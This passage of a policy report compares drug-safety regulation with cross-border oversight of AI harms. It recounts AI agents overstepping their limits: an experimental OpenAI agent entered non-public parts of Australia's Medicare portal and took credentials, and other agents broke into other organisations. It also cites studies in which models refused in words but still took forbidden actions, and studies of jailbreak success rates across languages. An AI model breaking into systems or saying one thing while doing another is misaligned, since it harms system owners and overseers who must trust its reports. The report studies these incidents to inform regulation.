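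The number of inspections avoided has grown. *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) reports that by December 2019 the FDA had put off 157 inspections in the EU after reading European reports. The EU had also carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA 14 at the EU's. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, gives figures for all of the FDA's mutual recognition agreements: 44 inspections in the 2022 fiscal year, 190 in 2023 and 198 in 2024. The FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* counts 392 routine inspections recognised in fiscal 2025, 368 in the EU and 24 in Britain. This total includes animal medicines, so it may not be directly comparable with the earlier ones. In the *Annual Regulatory GMP/GDP Inspection Survey 2025 Data* (2026) from EFPIA, the European trade association for research-based drug makers, members reported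 25% fewer inspections than in 2015–2019. EFPIA attributes the drop to reliance.

These figures mostly concern factories that nobody suspects of a problem. Regulators carry out a "for-cause" inspection after a complaint or some other sign of trouble. In fiscal 2025 the FDA recognised one foreign for-cause inspection in Britain and none in the EU, where it carried out 28 itself. Some of the 28 may have been at makers of medical devices, which the agreement does not cover. Even so, the difference suggests that the FDA relies on European inspectors for routine checks but tends to do its own inspection when it suspects a problem.

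The figures also don't show whether patients are safer. According to Abdoo, the FDA asked a committee of the US National Academies to study such agreements around the world, and the committee found a surprising lack of data on their successes and problems.

### Whether results from foreign patients apply at home

French and American inspectors who visit a factory in Lyon see the same equipment, so their findings are easy to share. Evidence about patients is harder to transfer, because patients and their medical care differ between countries. Section 314.106 of the FDA's regulations, *Foreign data*, sets three conditions for approving a drug on foreign clinical trials alone. The data must be applicable to the US population and US medical practice. Investigators of recognised competence must have run the trials. And the FDA must be able to accept the data as valid without inspecting the trial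 sites or, if it thinks an inspection is necessary, be able to validate them through one or in some other way.

Guideline E5, adopted in 1998 by the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), addresses the first of these conditions. ICH brings together regulators and drug companies to write common technical standards. E5 divides the relevant differences between populations into intrinsic ones, such as genetics, body weight and organ function, and extrinsic ones, such as diet, smoking and medical practice. It then describes how to assess how sensitive a drug is to these differences. A drug is more likely to be sensitive if, for example, a small change in dose has a large effect, or if people's genes strongly affect how fast they break it down.

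If there is reason to doubt that the foreign results apply, the regulator can ask for a bridging study, a smaller trial in the new population to test whether they do. If patients in both places respond similarly to the same dose, the regulator can accept the foreign trials without asking the company to repeat them. If the new population responds in the same way but at a lower dose, the regulator can often still accept the trials and approve the lower dose. Only a bigger difference would normally call for further large trials.

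The FDA does not always accept this reasoning. In 2022 it objected to an application for the cancer drug Tyvt, which the Chinese company Innovent and its American partner Eli Lilly had tested only in China. The companies argued that they had followed E5, but the agency replied that the trial did not reflect the racial diversity of the US population, according to BioPharm International's *FDA Nixes Approvals Based Only on Foreign Data*. The article also reports that regulators have accepted foreign data for highly novel treatments that serve neglected patients. Applied Clinical Trials, which carried the same article, reported that at least 25 applications based mainly or only on Chinese data were in preparation or under review. The FDA was therefore also responding to a trend, and it had less reason to be flexible about a drug that offered patients little beyond existing treatments.

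The two US regulations set a lower standard for foreign evidence of harm than for foreign evidence of benefit. A report of a death in Lima must reach the FDA within 15 days, and nobody first has to show that Peruvian patients resemble American ones. A Peruvian trial showing that the drug works can support an approval on its own only if it meets all three conditions. The difference makes sense because an irrelevant report wastes some of an official's time, while an irrelevant trial could lead the FDA to approve a drug that does not work. But the lower standard applies only to reporting, and the FDA still has to consider whether the harm is likely to occur in American patients before it changes a label or withdraws a drug.

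### How unevenly withdrawals spread

Much of today's reporting system is a response to thalidomide. The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and pregnant women in many countries took it for nausea. It caused severe birth defects, especially of the limbs, in about ten thousand children. Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany in late November 1961, days after a paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, warned the company. The British distributor followed in early December. In Canada it remained on sale until March 1962. Companies in Japan did not begin a recall until September 1962, nearly ten months after the German withdrawal. The FDA had never approved it.

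The drug was no safer or more useful for Canadian or Japanese women than for German women. The danger period lasts only a few weeks in early pregnancy, so every month of delay exposed women who became pregnant after the German company acted.

Later withdrawals have also been uneven. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) lists prescription medicines that regulators or companies withdrew because of side effects, almost all between 1953 and 2013. The list is based on a search of WHO records, regulators' websites and the medical literature. Only 43 of the 462 medicines (9.3%) were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 (39%) were withdrawn in a single country and the other 240 in at least two countries but not everywhere.

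These shares probably overstate the disagreement between regulators. Onakpoya and colleagues had no data on where each medicine had been approved, and a drug sold in only one country could not be withdrawn anywhere else. They also counted a medicine as withdrawn if just one formulation was. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* (2019) uses a stricter definition, treating a withdrawal as complete only if a country has removed every form of the medicine.

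The median gap between the first published report of an adverse reaction and the drug's first withdrawal in any country was six years, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. Onakpoya and colleagues found that regulators had become aware of harms sooner after a drug's launch, but had not consistently become quicker to act on them.

For 71% of the medicines, the best evidence available before the first withdrawal was case reports, which describe individual patients with no comparison group. Many regulators have therefore acted without waiting for a formal study. Case reports were the best evidence for 85% of drugs launched in the 1950s, but for 35% of those launched between 2000 and 2008, a group of only 26 drugs.

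Withdrawals were least common in Africa, with 63 medicines withdrawn, compared with 309 in Europe. The review's statistical comparison of continents is crude, since it assumes that a drug withdrawn in one country should have been withdrawn across the whole continent. But Onakpoya and colleagues also found that African countries usually took longer than European or North American ones to withdraw a drug after the first report of a reaction, and they cite a WHO estimate that only 4% of African countries had even moderately developed systems for monitoring drug safety. Many African regulators license imported drugs based on assessments done elsewhere for other populations. A company that wants to sell a drug has a reason to bring its approval to these regulators, but much less reason to tell them promptly if the drug turns out to be dangerous.

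### Whether different benefits and risks explain the gaps

Some of the variation is justified. Thalidomide, for example, turned out to be effective against a painful complication of leprosy. Brazil, where leprosy is much more common than in Europe, has used it for this since the 1960s, and the FDA approved it for the same complication in 1998, with strict controls for women who could become pregnant. The danger is the same everywhere, but the benefit depends on how many people have leprosy and what other treatments could help them. Brazil's policy has also done harm, as doctors there have recorded further births of children with thalidomide defects.

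The risk can also differ between countries. The epilepsy drug carbamazepine can cause a life-threatening skin reaction, mainly in people with a gene variant that is far more common in parts of Asia than in Europe. A warning from Thailand should therefore not lead to the same response in Denmark, where testing the patients most likely to carry the variant would be enough.

Regulators can also reasonably disagree when the evidence is weak. With only a dozen case reports, one may withdraw a drug while another adds a warning to the label. Onakpoya and colleagues say a drug can be withdrawn in one country and stay on sale in another partly because it is difficult to establish whether the drug caused the harm.

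These explanations do not fit the African figures well. Poorer countries may have good reasons to keep some drugs that richer ones can replace, but those reasons should not lengthen delays for drugs in general, whereas weak monitoring and too few staff would. The available data cannot show what share of the gaps was deliberate. For any one drug, though, it should be possible to find out whether the authority considered the foreign finding and gave a reason for keeping the drug, as Brazil could with leprosy. If the authority never considered the finding, differences in benefits and risks cannot be why the drug is still on sale.

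### What would work for AI

The company's duty to report would suit AI well, because a developer that runs its model on its own computers receives complaints from every country and often has the conversations that led to them. It may therefore learn of a harm before any authority does. In the invented case, a rule like the American one would have required the developer to tell country B about the two hospital admissions in country A within 15 days. A rule like the EU's Article 23 would have required it to report A's order at once. The pharmacy chain, like a drug distributor, could have met its own duty by passing serious cases to the developer.

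The EU's version would be the better one to copy for AI. The American rule covers only harms missing from the label, and AI products have no label that a regulator has approved. If the developer's documentation served as the label, the developer could list every imaginable fault there, and nothing would count as unexpected. The EU's version avoids this problem by requiring reports of all serious cases. Either version would need a different penalty, because most AI products have no approval to withdraw. Neither would work well for downloaded models, since the developer may never hear what happened to the people who used them.

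B's authority could also run the equivalent of a bridging study by putting A's dangerous dosing questions to the pharmacy app in B's language. This would test the harm locally without repeating A's investigation, and it would take days, whereas a trial in patients can take years. Following the EU–US agreement, B could also accept A's account of what the chatbot told its users and still choose a milder response.

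All of these methods assume a fixed product. If a bridging study shows that patients in Japan need half the dose, the result holds as long as the pill stays the same. But a test of the pharmacy app holds only for the version and instructions running that day, and the developer or the pharmacy chain can change either one the following week. WHO's check that the product is the same would have to be repeated after every significant change. The factory agreement would work even less well for AI, because inspectors can confirm that each batch of pills is identical, while a chatbot can give two people different answers to the same question.

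Another problem is that AI use has no unit comparable to a dose. Drug regulators can often make a medicine safe for a new population by lowering the dose, because they know how its effects change with the amount taken. With AI, one wrong answer about a blood thinner can put a user in hospital, whereas emotional dependence on a chatbot may take months of conversation to develop. An authority could limit the length of conversations, but it would have no established dose-response curve from which to work out a safe limit.

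Evidence about AI could be better than evidence about drugs in one respect. To find out whether a drug caused a reaction, doctors may have to give it to the patient again and see whether the reaction returns, which can be dangerous. An investigator can ask a chatbot the same question hundreds of times without hurting anybody and count how often it gives the harmful answer. But this works only if the version that caused the harm still exists. US drug companies must keep records of the adverse events they know about, including the raw data, for ten years. An equivalent duty for AI would have to cover the model itself and the instructions and filters used with it at the time.

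## Learning that an AI system has caused harm abroad

Drug companies must report serious harm to patients wherever in the world it occurs, but AI developers have mostly decided for themselves whom to tell and when. In September 2026 an Australian agency learned from an email that an AI system belonging to the American company OpenAI had broken into one of the agency's websites almost three months earlier.

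### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release. The model was working as an agent, meaning it could carry out a task in many steps and use the internet. Gibson reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) that the model's task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it gained access to non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare public health insurance scheme, runs this portal.

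The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

| Date (2026, Australian Eastern time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5am | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the intrusion after a review of past test and training runs |
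| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails an inbox where members of the public can report security problems |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Services Australia's security staff find the email in a daily check |
| 14 September | They start checking whether the reported weakness is real |
| 15 September | They confirm that it is |
| 19 September | The news has reached the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute |

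Anthony Albanese announced the intrusion on 24 September. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the agent had accessed public and non-public files, and investigators did not believe at that stage that it had obtained personal information. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

According to OpenAI's statement, as Gibson relays it, the model had run commands on the portal, retrieved internal files, aggregate statistics and credentials (the passwords or keys that control entry to a system), and written files of its own, but had not accessed individual patients' records. The email of 10 September had reported "no evidence" that the model accessed credentials. If Services Australia had relied on the email alone, it might have left exposed credentials in use.

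The company also disclosed activity at three other Australian bodies. Its agents had found an exposed access key and used it to query a Victorian health reporting system, and a model had obtained configuration details and logs from the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, attempts to get around access controls failed. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided this last case did not meet its criterion for disclosure.

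OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare intrusion and another 29 to report it. It told Australians that it had waited so it could investigate and give a full account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The report then took nine days to get from a government inbox to the Prime Minister's office. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, not for novel incidents of this kind.

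A legal deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. Such deadlines usually run from the day a company discovers an incident, so one would not have affected the first 54 days. A deadline for OpenAI also would not have sped up the government's handling. For people outside Australia, the first public notice was Albanese's press conference, 97 days after the intrusion.

### What Australia proposed

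OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had introduced measures to prevent further breaches (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). On 10 November the Australian government announced that AI companies operating in the country would have to follow mandatory safeguards, including breach reporting and independent checks of the most advanced models (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026).

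Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator would enforce the rules and could penalise companies that breach safety obligations, refuse independent checks or do not "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from the review, one of which suggests a new offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. Legislation is due in 2027.

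The review was more cautious than the announcement, recommending only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits. Its recommendation covers misaligned behaviour, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, as well as hacking. Neither the announcement nor the recommendation settles whether a company would have to tell Australia about harm in another country, such as New Zealand. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the rules.

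### What the reporting laws require

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires a company to report an intrusion by its own AI agent. Three states have passed reporting laws for developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones), and the EU has its own rules. Model providers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice to show how they comply with the AI Act.

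| Law | Event that counts | Deadline | Recipient | Does harm abroad count? | Must the company tell the foreign authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police | Yes, if it meets the definition | No |
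| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Essentially the same | 72 hours | State government | Probably | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Essentially the same | 72 hours | State government | Probably | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities in the EU | Mostly | No |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days for a first report | Same as Article 55 | Mostly | No |

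California's definition is narrow. It covers stealing or tampering with a model's weights, or losing control of a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident with one of a few listed causes. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI agent's escape has clearly met the definition so far. The two hospital admissions in the invented case would probably not meet it either, because a chatbot giving bad dosing advice does not amount to a loss of control.

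The EU's definition covers more everyday harm. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The hospital admissions could therefore count. Under the code, a provider has two days to send a first report about critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Updates like these would help correct errors such as the one about credentials in OpenAI's email.

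Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers hacking by an AI agent. OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) considers that incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be, while *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) questions whether even this report was required. Fischer and Presta point out that the break-in caused none of the harms listed in the Act, and that the Commission's guidance, which does include cybersecurity breaches, is not binding. It is also unclear whether the Act applies in the Medicare case, because it regulates models on the EU market and OpenAI was using this one only internally.

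### Why the reports stop short of other countries

If the Medicare intrusion had met the definitions and all these laws had been in force, OpenAI would have had to report it to New York and Illinois by about 15 August, to the AI Office by 17 August under the code, and to California by 27 August, all before 10 September. But none of the laws would have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

California does not limit its definition to harm within the state, so a death in Sydney could count. The law lets the state pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but does not list foreign governments. The 24-hour notice goes to an authority "with jurisdiction", which a company could read to include police abroad, but the law does not say so.

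Article 55 has no general territorial limit either, although a violation of fundamental rights counts only if it breaches EU law. The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which do not apply yet, are narrower. They require the provider to report to the authority of the member state where the incident occurred, so no authority would receive a report of an incident in Peru.

These laws could still help a foreign authority indirectly, since the AI Office or a US state might decide to warn it. But an official would have to notice that the harm matters elsewhere, have permission to share the information and know whom to contact. A rule like the one for medicines would avoid these steps by making the company itself notify every country where its product is on sale. For an agent that can reach websites anywhere, the company would also have to notify the country where the harm happened, even if the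 product is not on sale there.

### Notice from authorities and AI institutes

An authority can warn its counterparts directly, as EU members must do for certain dangerous AI systems. Outside such arrangements, a warning often depends on personal contacts. In infectious disease control, the International Health Regulations require each country to keep a national focal point that others can reach at all times, and to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. AI has no equivalent rules. A known contact matters because even a correct warning can go unread, as OpenAI's Medicare email about the weakness did for a day and a half.

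AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, have an international network, but its members took on no duty to warn one another about harm. Nine countries, including Australia, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the United States, formed it with the EU in November 2024. Their stated priorities at launch were research, testing, common guidance and the inclusion of more countries. The members have tested models together, including in several languages, which helps them compare results. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

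Most institutes also lack regulatory powers. They often see unreleased models under voluntary agreements that protect the developer's information, so an institute that finds a danger may need the company's permission to tell a foreign counterpart. In the Medicare case, Australia's own institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

### Databases, the press and courts

Public databases can help an authority find similar cases in several countries, but they include only cases that somebody has already published. The AI Incident Database has an entry for the Medicare case, dated 18 June because it was still that day in most of the world when the agent entered the portal. An official could wrongly conclude from the date that the warning was available in June, but the public learned of the intrusion only in September. According to the same database, the OECD, an organisation of mostly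 rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies incidents from news sources.

Journalists sometimes get information that companies have withheld. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment, Fischer and Presta report. Companies' announcements can also leave out what a foreign authority needs. Anthropic, another American developer, revealed in July that its agents had compromised at least three organisations, but had not named them by late September, according to Smalley and Greig. A regulator could not tell from that announcement whether any of them was in its country.

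Court files often contain more detail. In the United States, families who have sued chatbot companies have quoted long passages of conversations in their public complaints. But a complaint contains only one side's allegations, and many cases settle before a court rules on them. Judges also often keep internal company documents confidential.

A foreign authority or litigant can sometimes ask a US federal court for documents. Section 1782 of Title 28 of the US Code allows the court to order a person or company in its district to provide evidence for a proceeding abroad. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court held that this could include a European Commission competition investigation, even though the Commission had told the Court it did not want the evidence. The judge can still refuse to grant the order.

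### The Paris Call and the OECD framework

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

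The American absence matters most here because the United States is the home authority for most of the developers involved. If OpenAI sent an alert under the Call, it would be keeping a voluntary promise, and no regulator at home would check that it had told everyone it should. Google and Meta did sign a White House accord in September, but Fischer and Presta describe it as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits.

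In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for what a report should contain. Seven are mandatory, and the 29 cover matters such as the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. If countries adopted the framework, an official in Kenya could read a Japanese report and find the same kinds of facts in the same places. But the framework is voluntary, so even the mandatory criteria apply only to those who choose to use it. It also creates no channel for sending reports. The US state laws and EU law differ on which events must be reported, so a shared form would not by itself make their reports comparable.

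### Legal obstacles to passing on a file

An authority that wants to warn a counterpart may be unable to send the evidence behind its finding. Companies hand over trade secrets, such as a model's instructions or details of its training, because the law forbids officials to disclose them. Officials also keep evidence secret because a leak could warn a suspect, expose a witness or prejudice a trial. If the evidence reveals a weakness in a government system, security services may classify it. In November Australia published the review's recommendations before the full report, and Albanese suggested that the full report was delayed for national security reasons.

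Confidentiality agreements deal with these problems by setting conditions on the exchange. The receiving authority normally shows that its own law allows it to keep the material secret, including from freedom-of-information requests. It promises to use the material only for an agreed purpose, to ask before passing it on, and to warn the sender if a court demands it. The sender can usually still refuse to share the material.

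Confidentiality agreements can let regulators share information they would otherwise withhold, as medicines regulators have done. The FDA used to remove trade secrets from its factory inspection reports before sending them to Europe. In 2012 Congress allowed it to share trade secrets with foreign authorities that could protect them, and in August 2017 the FDA, the European Commission and the European Medicines Agency signed a commitment that let the Europeans see full reports. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, the Commission and member states may likewise exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed confidentiality arrangements with them.

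Companies can also waive confidentiality. Firms that want several competition authorities to approve a merger often let them discuss the file with each other, because this can speed up the decision. A developer accused of causing harm has much less reason to agree, so an authority investigating it should not count on a waiver.

Agreements work less well for criminal and classified files. Prosecutors normally exchange evidence through mutual legal assistance treaties. Requests can take months, and the evidence can often be used only in the case named in the request. Recipients of classified material usually cannot share it without the originator's consent, so a cybersecurity agency might know about a dangerous model and be unable to tell the consumer regulator in the same country. Cybersecurity agencies reduce this problem by writing short versions of warnings without the sensitive parts and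 marking each message to show how widely it may be shared.

A first warning rarely needs to include the protected material. In the hypothetical case, A could immediately tell B which chatbot and model were involved, what dangerous advice the chatbot gave and when, and what A had ordered. B could then begin its own tests while the two authorities negotiated over the hospital records and the developer's test results.

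## Checking whether the same harm can happen at home

Once B's authority knows which chatbot gave the dangerous advice in A, it has to work out whether the pharmacy app could do the same. If the app runs on the same model, and the conditions that led to the harm in A also exist in B, the authority should expect the harm until its own tests suggest otherwise. If the app runs on a different model, it may still have the fault, since developers train on much of the same text, but A's finding is much weaker evidence.

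### Is it the same model?

A product's name is weak evidence of which system is running, because a company can change the weights, instructions or filters and keep the name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints (addresses where software sends requests for a particular model) over more than four months. The checks detected 37 likely changes, and two providers would not give details. Developers can also miss changes in their own products. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded its Claude models' answers for weeks before anyone detected them, although the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak.

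B's authority therefore needs the following details, both for the chatbot in A and for the app in B.

| What to obtain | What it should cover |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact release, with any fine-tuning and the settings that control how much answers vary |
| Weights identifier | A code computed from the weights file, which shows whether two files are identical |
| System instructions | The full text that the company places ahead of every conversation |
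| Filters | Which questions and answers separate software blocks, and in which languages |
| Connected tools | Databases, websites and other software that the model can use |
| Change dates | When each of these changed, and which version was running when the patients in A got their answers |

The weights identifier is the hardest item to dispute. A standard formula turns the whole file into a short string, and changing a single number in the file produces a different string. If the strings from A and B match, the weights are the same. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that computes this string when the model starts, then signs a record linking the weights, the system instructions and the user's input to each answer. An authority could check such a record without holding the weights. The fault may remain even if the strings differ. For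 example, compressing the weights to save money changes the string, but the compressed model may still tell patients to double their dose.

The authority should ask for the full system instructions, because a published version may be incomplete. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of leaked system instructions, compared the leaked instructions for five Anthropic releases with the versions the company had published and found that the leaked texts were five to eight times as long. No other company in the study had a comparable dated public archive, so an authority could not make this comparison for their products.

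When one company builds on another's model, each may know only some of the details. In the invented case, the developer knows which weights it serves, while the pharmacy chain knows the instructions and tools it added. If the chain rents an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from a hosting company, the host may have compressed the weights without telling the chain. Of the 37 likely changes that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues detected, 34 were on open-weight models. B's authority has to question each company involved and check that their answers are consistent.

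An authority can check some of this from outside. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security methods, describes a test that compares a provider's answers with those from a reference copy of the weights. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test typically detected about 77% of the alterations that the test's developers tried. It needs the reference copy, so it works for open-weight models. For a closed model, an outsider can only compare the provider's current answers with its earlier ones, which can show that something changed but not which model is running.

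Open weights thus make it harder to find every product that uses a model, but easier to test the model itself. B's authority can download the file, add the pharmacy chain's instructions and run as many trials as it wants. But it should be careful about what it accepts as a match. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes a way for an auditor to check a hosted model on behalf of regulators, and defines a model's identity by its family and size. An auditor using that definition would catch a host that secretly substitutes a smaller model, but would treat two releases of the same family and size as identical even if the developer had fixed the dosing fault in one of them.

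### The same weights in different products

Matching weights do not guarantee matching behaviour, because a few sentences of instructions can change what a model does. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models as agents in simulated workplaces, including a pharmaceutical company. They prompted each model to misuse its tools, for example by retrieving patients' records. The system instructions ended with a reminder to check authorisation, with encouragement to use tools freely, or with neither. GPT-5.2 avoided every forbidden action in 73% of runs with the reminder, 31% with neither and 16% with the encouragement. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 95%, 80% and 74%, though much of its advantage came from using tools less often. Even with the reminder, in 219 runs across the six models, the model refused in words but took the forbidden action anyway. If the pharmacy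 app can place orders, B's testers must therefore check the orders as well as the replies.

The software around a model can also affect its safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) scored 60,112 answers from six models, which received questions either directly or through one of three scaffolds, meaning software that organises a model's work into steps or shares it among several copies. Two scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than two percentage points. The third, which splits a question into parts and merges the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points, but its effect varied widely between models. On questions testing whether a model just tells users what they want to hear, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

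B therefore has to test the app as customers use it. It cannot take A's failure rate and apply a standard correction for a different set-up.

### Differences between languages

The international network of AI safety institutes has tested how well models' safeguards hold across languages. It aimed to build a better, shared way of testing, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Institutes from eight countries and the EU took part, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The institutes translated prompts about privacy, crime and intellectual property into nine languages, along with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Singapore's institute ran the prompts in those languages and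 English on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and human annotators judged the answers.

Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but results in every language were within about 10–15% of the English result. Gaps for some harms were much larger. In the Japanese institute's analysis, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. Privacy safeguards were weaker in English than in most other languages. The main results come from a single run with few annotators, so small differences mean little.

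A later exercise tested two models as agents in nine languages, on tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report that one model behaved safely in about 33–57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in about 14–35%. They found no consistent pattern across languages. Each model had only 156 tasks per language, so a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

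Much larger samples also show no simple pattern across languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.9 million responses by putting 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 configurations of models from five developers, ten times each. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 configurations, including all 16 of Grok's, were less safe in English than in languages with little training data. Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. The paper found that failure to understand the prompts explained very little of the difference.

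The subject of a request can matter as well. *PowerBench* (2026) cites Pan and Xu's finding that Chinese companies' models are more likely to decline questions about China's politics when asked in Chinese than in English. A test of everyday requests in B's language would not reveal a difference like that.

If A's finding rests on tests in English, B's authority must repeat them both in English and in the languages its residents use, because models do not always answer in the language of the question. In the joint exercise, 62% of the answers to one set of Japanese prompts were in English.

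Not every authority can run such tests on its own. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the network's three published joint exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new fraud tasks for the agent exercise and annotated answers in Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran a model. Testing a narrow question like the dosing one need not be expensive, since Cartagena and Teixeira spent about $120 on more than 17,000 runs. An authority without its own testers still needs people who can design the trials, speakers of the local language to judge the answers, and access to the model that the company cannot withdraw if the results embarrass it.

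### Users, services and the law

Harm can also depend on who uses the product. If A had found that teenagers became dependent on a companion chatbot, B would need to know how many of its own teenagers use it and whether the company checks ages the same way in B. Testers could open accounts as 14-year-olds and see what happens. In the blood thinner case, older patients are the vulnerable group, and a pharmacy's app probably reaches more of them than a general chatbot does.

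The same answer can be safe in one country and dangerous in another because local products and services differ. A pink tablet of warfarin, a common blood thinner, contains 5 mg in Britain and 1 mg in the United States. A chatbot that identifies the tablet by its colour could get the dose badly wrong in B even if it never did in A. A model may also send a user in crisis to a helpline that does not exist in B. In one Farsi answer from the joint language exercise, the model refused to reveal defence secrets but then recommended messaging apps popular with Farsi speakers, such as Telegram, for passing on such information. The English answer did not include this advice.

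Law affects what counts as a harm. Canadian evaluators in the same exercise found that a prompt meant to test for copyright violations asked about a T. S. Eliot poem whose copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. If A's authority acted because the chatbot broke a rule that B does not have, B should look for an underlying injury. If there was none, B may have nothing to test.

### How many trials are enough

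Suppose A's investigators put the dosing question to the chatbot many times, and 4% of the answers told the user to double the dose. B's authority asks the pharmacy app the same question 100 times in B's language. This test is much like a bridging study for a drug. One harmful answer would show that the harm can happen in B, but suppose all 100 answers are safe.

If the app's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* separate trials are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At A's rate of 4%, the chance of 100 clean trials is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 1.7%. A clean run is therefore strong evidence that the app fails less often than the chatbot did, but poor evidence that the app is safe, because at a failure rate of 0.5% the authority would still see 100 clean trials 61% of the time. If customers ask 10,000 such questions a month, a 0.5% failure rate would produce about 50 dangerous answers.

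| True failure rate in B | Chance that 100 trials are all clean | Clean trials needed to rule out this rate with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.7% | 74 |
| 2% | 13% | 149 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

Before testing, the authority should decide which failure rate it wants to rule out. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes this order for AI regulation generally. An authority first sets an acceptable failure rate, and statistical testing then puts an upper limit on the actual rate. For advice that could cause internal bleeding, 100 trials would be far too few.

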